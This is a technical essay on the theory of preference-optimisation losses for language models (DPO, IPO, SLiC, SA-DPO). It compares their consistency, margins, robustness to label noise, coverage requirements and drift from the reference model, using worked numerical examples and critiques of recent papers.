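Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and let z be the scaled score for A over B. The loss is f(z) when a rater prefers A and f(−z) when a rater prefers B, so the expected loss is 0.8·f(z) + 0.2·f(−z).

For the logistic loss, the slope of this expression is σ(z) − 0.8. It reaches zero at z = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, the log-odds of the preference.

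For the hinge loss, the expected loss between z = −1 and z = 1 is 0.8(1 − z) + 0.2(1 + z) = 1 − 0.6z, which falls as z rises. Beyond z = 1, comparisons that favour A add no loss, while the loss from those that favour B keeps growing, so the expected loss rises and its minimum is at z = 1.

For the squared loss, the expected loss is 0.8(z − 1)² + 0.2(z + 1)² = z² − 1.2z + 1, which is smallest at z = 0.6. In general, the minimum is at z = 2η − 1.

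| Raters who prefer A | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 2.944 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | no finite value | 1 or more | 1 |

The hinge loss learns which answer most raters prefer, but not how large that majority is. The share of raters who prefer an answer is σ(z) for a logistic score z and (1 + z)/2 for a squared-loss score, whereas a hinge score of 1 is consistent with a majority of any size.

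With a slope of γ = 0.1, the log-ratio difference ρ is ten times z. The logistic loss multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by about a million for the 80 per cent pair and by 58 for a 60 per cent pair. The squared loss multiplies them by 403 and 7.4, and the hinge loss by 22,000 in both cases.

A policy also has to fit all its pairs at once. Scores are differences, so the score for A over C must equal the score for A over B plus the score for B over C. Log-odds add up this way whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds. The hinge loss's targets never add up for three answers in strict order, because each target is 1. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 80 per cent of the time each, the scores that minimise the total hinge loss are 1, 1 and 2 respectively, so each score is the number of steps between the two answers in the ranking.

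The squared loss's targets add up only if the probability of a preference is a linear function of the difference in rewards. Even then, two targets of 0.6 add up to 1.2, which would correspond to an impossible preference probability of 110 per cent. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) concedes that this linear model is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

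### From low loss to correct predictions

For all three losses, the best score is on the majority's side of zero. This property is called Bayes consistency, or Fisher consistency, and it means that any predictor that minimises the expected loss over all possible predictors also predicts preferences as accurately as possible. Wills and colleagues prove it for the logistic loss and note that the result is standard. They call this accuracy contextual preference accuracy. Its maximum is the average of max(η, 1 − η), so no predictor can exceed 80 per cent on a pair that splits raters 80 to 20.

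Training only approaches the minimum, so it matters how much accuracy a small excess loss can cost. Wills and colleagues give this bound:

(best accuracy − accuracy) ≤ √2 · √(logistic risk − lowest logistic risk)

Here risk means expected loss, and both "best" and "lowest" range over all predictors. To prove the bound, let q = σ(z) be the predicted probability of a preference. If q and η lie on opposite sides of one half, the prediction lowers expected accuracy by |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η − q|. The excess logistic loss on the pair equals the KL divergence between the true split of raters and the predicted one, and Pinsker's inequality bounds |η − q| by the square root of half that divergence. Averaging over pairs preserves the bound because the square root is concave.

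The bound can be nearly tight. If the score on the 80 per cent pair is very slightly negative, the accuracy is 20 per cent, a shortfall of 0.6. The logistic loss is then 0.693 against a minimum of 0.500, so the bound on the shortfall is √2 · √0.193 = 0.62. The bound guarantees an accuracy within one percentage point of the ceiling only if the excess loss is below 0.00005.

By the same calculation, the hinge loss gives the most direct guarantee about the direction of a preference, although minimising it reveals the least about the preference's strength. On the 80 per cent pair, a score of zero or below gives an excess hinge loss of at least 0.6. This equals the accuracy that such a score can lose, so the excess error never exceeds the excess hinge risk. Under the squared loss, the corresponding excess is 0.6² = 0.36, so the bound on the excess error is again the square root of the excess risk.

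### Preferences that no reward can express

The guarantee above applies to a predictor that can score each pair independently, which DPO cannot do. In the earlier example with three answers, raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 80 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two preferences imply that raters would prefer A to C 94 per cent of the time, so no scalar reward fits all three.

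Wills and colleagues measure this misfit by adding the log-odds around the triangle. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 1.386, 1.386 and −1.386, so their sum, called the curl, is 1.386. The curl is always zero when the log-odds are differences between rewards. The triangle-curl is the average squared curl over randomly drawn triples of answers, and it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

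If the three pairs are equally common, DPO's best fit predicts preferences of about 72.5, 72.5 and 87.5 per cent. It understates the two adjacent preferences and overstates the third, but it still ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is unaffected.

The triangle-curl also bounds the excess risk that remains however large the network is. Suppose each comparison draws both answers uniformly and independently from A, B and C. The triangle-curl is then 0.427, and the upper bound on the excess risk is a twenty-fourth of that, or 0.018. The true value is about 0.012. A lower bound also holds for models and preferences whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If they stay between 10 and 90 per cent, this bound is 0.0007, which is loose.

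Cyclic preferences cause a worse problem. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 per cent of the time, the logistic loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. Every score is then zero, and the accuracy is 50 per cent. A strict ranking that agrees with two of the three preferences would reach 60 per cent. So minimising the logistic loss over the scores DPO can express does not find the most accurate of them, although the same loss is Bayes consistent over all predictors.

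For finite data, Wills and colleagues split the excess risk into three parts. One shrinks as the network grows, another shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and the third, the triangle-curl term, does not shrink with either. Their analysis assumes that both answers in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, so it does not cover datasets that take every preferred answer from a large model and every rejected answer from a small one.

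### Model classes that can barely separate a pair

Training searches only a limited class of predictors, H, so Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study H-consistency. A loss is H-consistent if coming close to the lowest loss in H also means coming close to the lowest error in H. They prove that, for some classes, no such guarantee can hold for the usual surrogate losses.

The theorem assumes that the class of scoring functions includes the function that scores every answer zero and, for any given pair of answers, a function that ranks that pair correctly. Its main condition, which Mohri and Zhong call equicontinuity, is that for any ε > 0 there is a pair of answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in the class. They have near-synonymous answers in mind.

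The proof uses a single pair that no member of the class can separate by as much as ε = 0.01, and assumes that every rater prefers the second answer. Some member ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest error in the class is 0. The zero function produces a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a prediction for the first answer, so its error is 1. Giving half credit for ties would make its error 0.5, and the argument would still hold. The logistic loss of the zero function is log 2 = 0.6931, and no member can get below log(1 + exp(−0.01)) = 0.6882.

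The zero function is therefore within 0.005 of the lowest loss in its class but has the worst possible error. As ε shrinks, the difference in loss approaches zero while the difference in error stays at 1. Any bound that holds for every distribution must then allow an excess error of 1 at an excess loss of zero, which makes it vacuous.

This result is compatible with that of Wills and colleagues because the two papers measure excess loss from different baselines. Over all predictors, the infimum of the loss on this pair is 0, since a large enough score makes the loss arbitrarily small. Measured from that baseline, the zero function's excess loss is 0.693 instead of 0.005. The calibration bound then allows an error of up to √2 · √0.693 ≈ 1.18, so it holds but is uninformative. Wills and colleagues would count what Mohri and Zhong describe as inconsistency as approximation error. Both theorems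 are correct, but neither gives a guarantee for a model that cannot separate the pair.

*Mind the Gap* goes too far in claiming, in its abstract, that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. A tied or misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least log 2 (about 0.693), so the error rate cannot exceed the average loss divided by log 2, whatever the model class, and must reach zero if the loss does. In the one-pair example, the loss stays well above zero.

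It is also doubtful that language models satisfy the main condition. The limit on separation has to hold for every model in the class at once, and the continuity of each model, which Mohri and Zhong rely on, does not guarantee this. Elsewhere they treat language models as having unbounded logits (the raw scores behind their token probabilities), so that training can scale score differences up without limit. That is incompatible with a limit on separation, because if any model in the class ranks a pair correctly by a small amount, scaling its scores can separate the pair as widely as one likes. Mohri and Zhong themselves prove that DPO is consistent for a finite set of pairs with consistent labels and scalable scores.

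The theorem is more relevant when training limits how far scores can move. A short run does this, and so can low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones.

### What a margin buys

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a margin, written here as m because their symbol, γ, already stands for the slope. Their first version requires every model in the class to separate every pair by at least m. The excess error under DPO's loss is then at most the excess loss divided by βm, apart from terms for the limits of the class. Ordinary neural networks don't meet this requirement, because if a continuous model prefers one answer on some prompts and the other answer on others, its score must pass through zero somewhere between them.

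The practical version shifts the loss instead, replacing f(z) with f(z − m). A correctly ranked pair now has a small loss only when z exceeds m. A misranked pair has a loss of at least f(−m), so the error rate is at most the shifted risk divided by f(−m). The corresponding bound on excess error has an additional term, which Mohri and Zhong call the margin approximation gap. This term is large when the model class cannot reach the margin.

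Because of that term, the original problem remains. In the one-pair example, with m = 1 and scores limited to 0.01, the gap is at least log(1 + exp(0.99)) / log(1 + exp(1)) = 0.994, so the new bound still permits an error of essentially 1. The results also do not establish the paper's claim that a margin is necessary, because the same proof works with m = 0 and gives the unshifted loss a bound of the same form with its own gap.

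A margin also changes the best score under the logistic loss. With m = 1, it rises from 1.386 to 2.15 for an 80 per cent pair, and from 0.405 to 0.73 for a 60 per cent pair. Because the score is no longer the log-odds, the policy separates answers more widely than the raters' preferences warrant and no longer approaches the KL-penalised optimum for their rewards.

Mohri and Zhong accept that a fixed margin is wrong for near-synonyms and propose a margin that grows with the difference between the answers. Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO) uses the loss

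log(1 + exp(−(βρ − τΔ))),

where Δ is a distance between the two answers and τ sets its scale. The distance can come from text embeddings, from edit distance or from the gap in a separate reward model's scores. Two identical answers have Δ = 0, which gives back ordinary DPO.

### Ranking losses by their tails

If a model's score differences cannot exceed K, and the margin m is larger than K, the ratio f(K − m)/f(−m) is a lower bound on the margin approximation gap. Mohri and Zhong rank losses by this ratio and prefer small values, which favours losses that rise more steeply for misranked pairs. For the hinge loss raised to the power k, the ratio is (1 − K/(1 + m))ᵏ. With K = 1 and m = 2, it is 0.67 for the hinge loss, 0.62 for the logistic, 0.44 for the squared hinge and 0.30 for the cubic hinge.

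The ranking compares upper bounds on error, and a looser bound does not imply a larger error. It also groups IPO with the squared hinge, although the underlying theorem requires a loss that never increases and IPO's squared loss increases beyond its target. Mohri and Zhong contrast bounded losses, whose ratio tends to 1 as the margin grows, with polynomial hinges, whose ratio they say decays to zero. By their own formula, the ratio tends to 1 for polynomial hinges too. A steeper loss, which penalises misranked pairs more severely, also gives mislabelled pairs more influence.

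In their experiments on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with LoRA and a margin of 1, the final ranking accuracy was 71.6 per cent for DPO, 94.5 for IPO and 99.7 for the cubic hinge, which is the order the theory predicts. But *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of the labels in this dataset are noise, and no model could predict 99.7 per cent of such labels on new pairs. That figure most likely describes pairs the model had trained on. If so, the cubic hinge was the best of the three at memorising the labels, including the wrong ones.

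A second experiment used 100 synthetic pairs of near-synonyms. DPO finished with a loss of 0.17 and separated the synonyms' learned scores by about 1.70, while SA-DPO finished with a loss of 0.003 and separated them by about 6.32. Mohri and Zhong interpret the losses as showing that DPO learned a spurious preference in order to satisfy a margin. However, standard DPO has no margin, and SA-DPO learned the stronger preference. For any given score, SA-DPO's loss is at least as high as DPO's, so it can only have reached a lower loss by separating the synonyms further.

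The results on ordinary preference data are more convincing. The next table gives the share of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs. A pair is "distinct" if the distance between its two answers is above the median, and "ambiguous" if it is below.

| Model and data | Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Distinct | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
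| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Ambiguous | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Most ambiguous fifth | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k | Distinct | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k | Ambiguous | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.746 |

Most of the gains over DPO are around two percentage points, and the largest, on the most ambiguous pairs, is 11 points. SimPO and SA-DPO had the same average margin, about 0.7, but SimPO also drops the reference model. DPO with a constant margin of 0.7 would have been a better control, but the paper does not report it. Mohri and Zhong also generated answers to 200 prompts, and a ranking model called PairRM ranked SA-DPO's answer above DPO's 58.5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 52 to 65 per cent.

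### Curvature, the normalising policy and coverage

Agarwal and colleagues set a more ambitious target than accuracy on pairs. They ask how far the trained policy π is from a benchmark policy π* that gives every pair its ideal score. Their framework covers any loss applied to a difference of log-ratios, where the ratio compares the policy with a normalising policy μ. DPO and IPO use the reference model as μ, while SLiC sets μ = 1. If the excess loss is ε, they prove that

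KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½·exp(R)·Cε/c.

Here c measures the curvature of the loss, C measures how well the data cover the answers π* would give, and R is the largest log-ratio difference in either direction.

Curvature matters because a low loss identifies the right score only if the loss rises as the score moves away. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as scores grow. If 99.9 per cent of raters agree on a pair, the best logistic score is 6.9, and overshooting to 9 raises the loss by only about 0.001. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so overshooting by 2 always adds 4. Under the theorem, this makes IPO preferable to DPO.

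The theorem applies only if the benchmark exists, meaning that some policy in the class attains the ideal score on every pair. Under the logistic loss, this requires Bradley–Terry to hold. In an appendix to the published version, Agarwal and colleagues relax the condition to approximate agreement. The hinge loss cannot satisfy the exact condition for three strictly ordered answers, because its ideal score for the first over the third is not the sum of its ideal scores for the first over the second and the second over the third. The exact theorem therefore does not apply to SLiC, which uses the hinge loss, although the paper includes SLiC in its list of methods.

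They tested the prediction by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit summarisation, with the logistic or the squared loss and with the reference model or a uniform policy as μ. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and used 0.1 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss. A Gemini 1.0 Ultra model compared the resulting summaries with those of the starting model. Under the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. Under the squared loss, it rose at a similar rate and stayed high.

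| Loss and normalising policy | Average log-ratio difference at the end | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, reference model (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic, uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared, reference model (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared, uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

At β = 0.1, a log-ratio difference of 73.2 implies 99.9 per cent certainty about which summary a rater would prefer, far more than human judgements of summaries justify. The same difference makes the factor ½·exp(R) about 3 × 10³¹ for DPO, compared with 54 for IPO. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for DPO here, which is consistent with the collapse but does not explain it.

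The contrast comes partly from β and partly from the shape of the loss. For a pair in which one response is preferred 80 per cent of the time, the optimal log-ratio difference is 13.9 under the logistic loss at β = 0.1 and 1.2 under the squared loss at β = 0.5. The policies would therefore have ended at different distances from the reference model even if both had learned the preferences perfectly.

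The benchmark that training approaches depends on the normalising policy μ. Under Bradley–Terry, the logistic loss leads to π* ∝ μ·exp(r/β). If μ is the reference model, this is the KL-penalised optimum. If μ is uniform, the reference model disappears and every possible text starts with equal weight. In the earlier example of two answers with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1, the better answer's probability at β = 1 is 0.40 with the reference model and 0.73 without it. However, when all possible texts are included, only a very low reward can keep an absurd one improbable without the reference model.

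In the experiments, using the reference model was consistently better than using a uniform distribution under the squared loss. Under the logistic loss, the choice made no visible difference when outputs were compared with the starting model's. When judges compared the two versions directly, they slightly preferred the uniform version early on and the reference version after about 5,000 steps, when both were already producing bad summaries.

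In the framework, SLiC's supervised term and early stopping both restrict the available policies. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model amounts to assuming that the benchmark is also near that model.

Coverage requires the dataset to contain the kinds of answer the benchmark policy would write. It is enough that, for some constant C, the benchmark's probability π*(y|x) is at most C times the probability of y in the data. If the benchmark gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and that answer makes up 1 per cent of the data, C must be at least 50. No loss can compensate for missing answers, because the comparisons contain no information about them.

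Preference data can cover one good policy, which is called single-policy coverage, or every policy that training might produce. *SquareχPO* (2025) describes single-policy coverage as the gold standard in offline reinforcement learning because covering every policy requires such broad data. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) identifies the type of coverage required as the key difference between RLHF and DPO. Offline RLHF can work with single-policy coverage if it is pessimistic about answers that are poorly represented in the data, and DPO has no such mechanism. The bound of Agarwal and colleagues appears to need only coverage of π*, but it also assumes that all log-probabilities are bounded. This assumption keeps every policy within a factor of exp(R/2) of π*, so data that cover π* also cover every other policy, but the guarantee weakens exponentially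 as R grows.

### Wrong labels

Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer response A in a pair, and a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random. The share of the pair's labels that favour A is then 0.8(1 − ε) + 0.2ε, or 68 per cent when ε = 0.2. The best logistic score falls from 1.386 to 0.754 and the best squared-loss score from 0.6 to 0.36, while the best hinge score stays at 1. With unlimited data, random flips never change which response is preferred as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

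Label flips distort the strength of a preference. Under the squared loss, every target shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so targets that added up before the flips still do. Log-odds shrink unevenly, so the data may no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. If rewards put A one unit above B and B one unit above C, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. After 20 per cent of labels flip, they are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99, and the first two no longer add up to the third. Careless raters can therefore create a triangle-curl where the underlying preferences have none.

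With limited data, wrong labels can also reverse predictions. Im and Li analyse this for the GPO family, so their "SLiC" is the normalised hinge. They model prompts as points clustered around two directions on a sphere, with a different correct response token for each cluster. They study the model after a limited number of training steps rather than at convergence.

In their theorem, if the clusters are tight and well separated, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until the share of flipped labels, ε, comes within a term of order √(log N/N) of one half, where N is the number of training examples. For looser clusters, the required N grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithms. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10 to 40 per cent therefore takes about 16 times as much data.

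The first training step shows why. Each loss gives all pairs the same weight at that step, and a flipped pair contributes a gradient in exactly the wrong direction. Flipped pairs therefore shrink the average gradient by the factor 1 − 2ε, while random variation in that average shrinks like 1/√N. The average gradient stands out from this variation only if N is large compared with 1/(1 − 2ε)². This holds whether the loss is logistic, hinge or squared, so the theorem does not rank them.

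Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on two of Anthropic's datasets of model behaviours, flipping up to half the labels. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the average embeddings of positive and negative examples were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up well as more labels were flipped. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the distance was 5.1, and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. The trends were similar under all three losses. However, these tasks resemble binary questions, so the results are weaker evidence about long answers that differ in many ways.

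Random flips are also the easy case. Raters probably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and if more than half of them misjudge a pair, all three losses will learn the wrong order however much data there is. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for flip rates that vary from pair to pair. *SquareχPO* instead replaces the log loss with the squared error of the predicted probability. This has the form of the Savage loss, so the loss on a mislabelled pair is at most 1.

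### What accuracy on pairs leaves unsaid

Take a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives A probability 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.1. Raters compare only A and B, and 80 per cent prefer A. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of A over B are four times what they were, rising from 1.25 to 5. Two very different policies achieve this:

| Policy | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
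|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| First trained policy | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Second trained policy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 5 |

Both trained policies have the lowest possible loss and the highest possible accuracy on the pair. One usually writes the answer that most raters prefer, while the other nearly always writes an answer that nobody has judged, which could be nonsense. The hinge and squared losses also give such policies the same value, because they too depend only on the odds of A over B. In Agarwal and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of coverage, and it would persist even with unlimited comparisons of A and B.

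Ranking accuracy can be a misleading measure of a policy even when the data cover every answer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a policy can rank all its answers correctly while giving them almost equal probabilities, so it will still often write the worst one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes more generally that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that decreasing the loss increases expected reward.

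## How the shape of a loss limits drift from the reference model

When every rater prefers the same answer, the logistic loss has no finite minimum, unlike the hinge and squared losses. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty in DPO's objective therefore has no effect on the optimum for such pairs. They designed IPO so that the penalty would still affect the optimum.

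### Certain preferences under the logistic loss

Suppose raters always prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry model can give this preference a probability of 1 only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), so an infinite gap gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to ρ, −βσ(−βρ), is likewise negative everywhere. Raising β from 0.01 to 100 makes the loss steeper at the start of training, but the loss still has no minimum at any finite ρ.

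This can happen even when the true preference isn't certain. If 80 per cent of raters prefer A and three raters judge the pair, all three choose A with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, and the dataset then records the preference as certain. With one label per pair, which is common, the dataset records every preference as certain. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has a free parameter for every answer. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum only as ρ goes to infinity on every pair, for any β. This happens if the rejected answers lose all their probability while the preferred answers keep any of theirs, so the policy can end up generating texts that appear nowhere in the dataset.

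RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss as DPO, which can push the gap between rewards up without limit. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty counteract them. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so Fisch and colleagues train one first, then train the policy to match its reward differences under the loss (r(y_w) − r(y_l) − βρ)². If every preferred answer has a reward of 1 and every rejected answer has a reward of 0, this becomes (1 − βρ)², which is IPO.

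Real training runs end while ρ is still finite. Once βρ is large, the slope of the loss shrinks by a factor of about e each time ρ grows by 1/β, so each such increase takes roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. β therefore affects how far the policy drifts in a run of fixed length, even though it doesn't change where the minimum lies.

### Deriving IPO

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). For each prompt, it asks for the policy that maximises

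E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

Here p(y ≻ y′) is the share of raters who prefer y to y′, μ is the distribution from which the dataset's answers were sampled, Ψ is any non-decreasing function of a probability, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty.

If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then the first term is the average of r(y) − r(y′). The policy doesn't affect r(y′), so this is the RLHF objective again. Log-odds have no upper limit and rise steeply near certainty, so raising a preference from 99 to 99.33 per cent counts as much as raising one from 50 to 60 per cent.

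IPO takes Ψ to be the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The reward of an answer is then p(y ≻ μ), its average win rate against the dataset's answers, and the optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so ρ can never exceed 1/τ at the optimum, even if raters always agree.

To turn this into a loss on preference pairs, we take logarithms and subtract, which shows that every pair of answers satisfies ρ(y, y′) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ at the optimum π*. The average squared difference between the two sides is therefore zero at π*. If μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same answers, it is zero only at π*.

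A dataset contains labels rather than win rates, so Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with a label I, which is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. For a given pair, the label does not equal this difference, even on average. But when the square is expanded, the only term that involves both the label and the policy is the average of ρ·I. Since ρ is one answer's term minus the other's, and both answers are drawn independently from μ, this average is the same whether one uses the label or the difference in win rates. The derivation therefore doesn't cover datasets whose preferred and rejected answers come from different models.

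Each comparison counts in both orders, once with label 1 and once with label 0, which gives

½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

The first term on the right is the IPO loss. Its target for ρ is half of 1/τ because the reversed copy of each pair pulls ρ towards zero.

If the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability and A is always preferred to B, their win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, since each answer ties with itself. IPO then gives A a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 1 in all three cases.

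### The optimum depends on what the answers competed against

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO's ideal optimum does not depend on how often each pair appears, but IPO's does because an answer's win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows this dependence by writing IPO's optimum in terms of the full table of preferences multiplied by μ. Azar and colleagues give an example with four answers. Each row below shows how often raters prefer that answer to each of the others.

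| Answer | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Answer 4 beats every other answer, and IPO's optimum at τ = 0.1 gives it a probability of 0.78 if μ and the reference model are uniform. If answer 2 made up 70 per cent of the dataset's answers and the others 10 per cent each, answer 1 would have the highest win rate, 0.79 compared with 0.73 for answer 4.

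Azar and colleagues report that DPO chose answer 1 at τ = 0.1, and they attribute this to its 99 per cent win rate over answer 2. At the exact optimum of the DPO loss, however, the derivative is zero, so each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. Because a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, DPO's rewards rank answers by p(y ≻ μ), just as IPO's do. Answer 4 therefore comes first when all pairs are equally common. The reported choice of answer 1 presumably reflects the sampled data or the training run.

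### ΨPO and GPO

Later papers sometimes merge ΨPO with Tang and colleagues' GPO because a single function defines each member of either family, and both families include DPO and IPO. ΨPO maximises an objective containing a non-decreasing function of a preference probability, whereas GPO minimises a loss containing a function of βρ, and that function must be decreasing at zero.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines ΨPO as the average of a convex function of βρ and lists the logistic, squared and hinge losses as instances, but that is the definition of GPO. IPO is named after the identity function, which in the paper's formula would give the loss βρ. Minimising that loss would make the preferred answers ever less likely.

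Another difference between the two families is that any GPO loss can be computed from labelled pairs alone, whereas a ΨPO objective needs Ψ of a preference probability. A single label is an unbiased estimate of that probability, but if Ψ is nonlinear, Ψ of the label is a biased estimate of Ψ of the probability. When Ψ is the log-odds, for example, the estimate from one label is plus or minus infinity. Azar and colleagues derive their loss on sampled labels only when Ψ is the identity.

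IPO links the families of losses because it can also be derived from a reward model. Tang and colleagues note that a reward model trained with the squared loss learns p(y ≻ μ), the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from μ, up to a constant and a change of scale. This holds without any assumption about how raters choose. Substituting the policy for that reward gives IPO.

### The losses near the starting point

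Training starts at ρ = 0, and near that point a smooth loss is close to a parabola:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½f″(0)·β²ρ².

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term rewards a higher ρ, which is the preference part of the loss. The third term penalises ρ², which discourages movement away from the reference model in either direction. The relative strength of these two terms depends on the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|. Tang and colleagues show that, while the approximation holds, a loss with parameter β acts like the squared loss with β multiplied by this ratio.

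For the logistic loss, f′(z) = −σ(−z) and f″(z) = σ(z)σ(−z). At zero these are −1/2 and 1/4, so the ratio is 1/2. The same calculation for the other losses gives the following values.

| Loss | f′(0) | f″(0) | Ratio | Minimum of the parabola | Minimum of the actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | z = 2 | none |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | z = 2 | none |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | z = 1 | none |
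| Squared | −2 | 2 | 1 | z = 1 | z = 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | z = 1 | z ≥ 1 |
| Hinge | −1 | 0 | 0 | none | z ≥ 1 |

By this measure, DPO needs twice the β of the squared loss to restrain drift equally. At β = 0.1, it resembles the squared loss at β = 0.05, whose target is ρ = 20. But at ρ = 20 the logistic loss still has a slope of −0.12 with respect to z, while its quadratic expansion is flat. The expansion therefore gives DPO a finite target that it doesn't have, and doesn't show the failure that Azar and colleagues describe.

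The hinge loss has the opposite mismatch. It is exactly linear around zero, so it has no ρ² penalty until z reaches 1, where its slope drops abruptly to zero. Tang and colleagues say that the expansion doesn't suit this loss because it isn't smooth, but the kink is at z = 1, not near zero.

The tail of the loss, meaning its shape at large z, is a better guide to drift than the ratios at zero. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with all six losses, over a range of β, and recorded the median KL divergence during training. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to the reference model. The hinge loss came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses allowed the most drift. Ranking the losses by their ratios at zero would have put the exponential loss alongside the squared loss and the hinge loss last. At small β, the six losses barely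 differed.

### Three answers and six losses

A problem with three answers and no prompt is small enough to solve by hand. Azar and colleagues gave the policy one parameter per answer, started it from a uniform reference model, and trained it on three comparisons: A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every τ they tried. The answers' win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so under IPO A ends up exp(1/(3τ)) times as likely as B, and B is more likely than C by the same factor.

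| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their six losses at β = 1. The policy converged on A under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, but stayed closer to uniform under the squared, hinge and truncated quadratic losses. (Their paper describes the second group by the condition f′ ≤ 0, evidently a misprint for f′ ≥ 0.) At the exact optimum for the squared loss, A has a probability of 0.56. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses reach zero once A is e times as likely as B and B is e times as likely as C, which gives A a probability of 0.67.

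These last two losses limit the policy's drift only because training stops once they reach zero. If a large step overshoots, or updates on other data widen the gap, only the squared loss narrows it again.

Azar and colleagues also consider answers that never win, which are common when a dataset is small and the number of possible answers is huge. They report that DPO drives such an answer's probability to zero at every τ, but IPO does not. As printed, their example dataset contains only A over B and B over A. Neither loss would change the parameter for C, the answer that never wins, on those two comparisons, so the result must depend on a pair that C loses. If A over C is added, IPO at τ = 1 lowers C's probability from 0.33 to 0.23 and DPO lowers it towards zero, which matches the behaviour they describe.

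### Why the ρ² penalty is not the KL penalty

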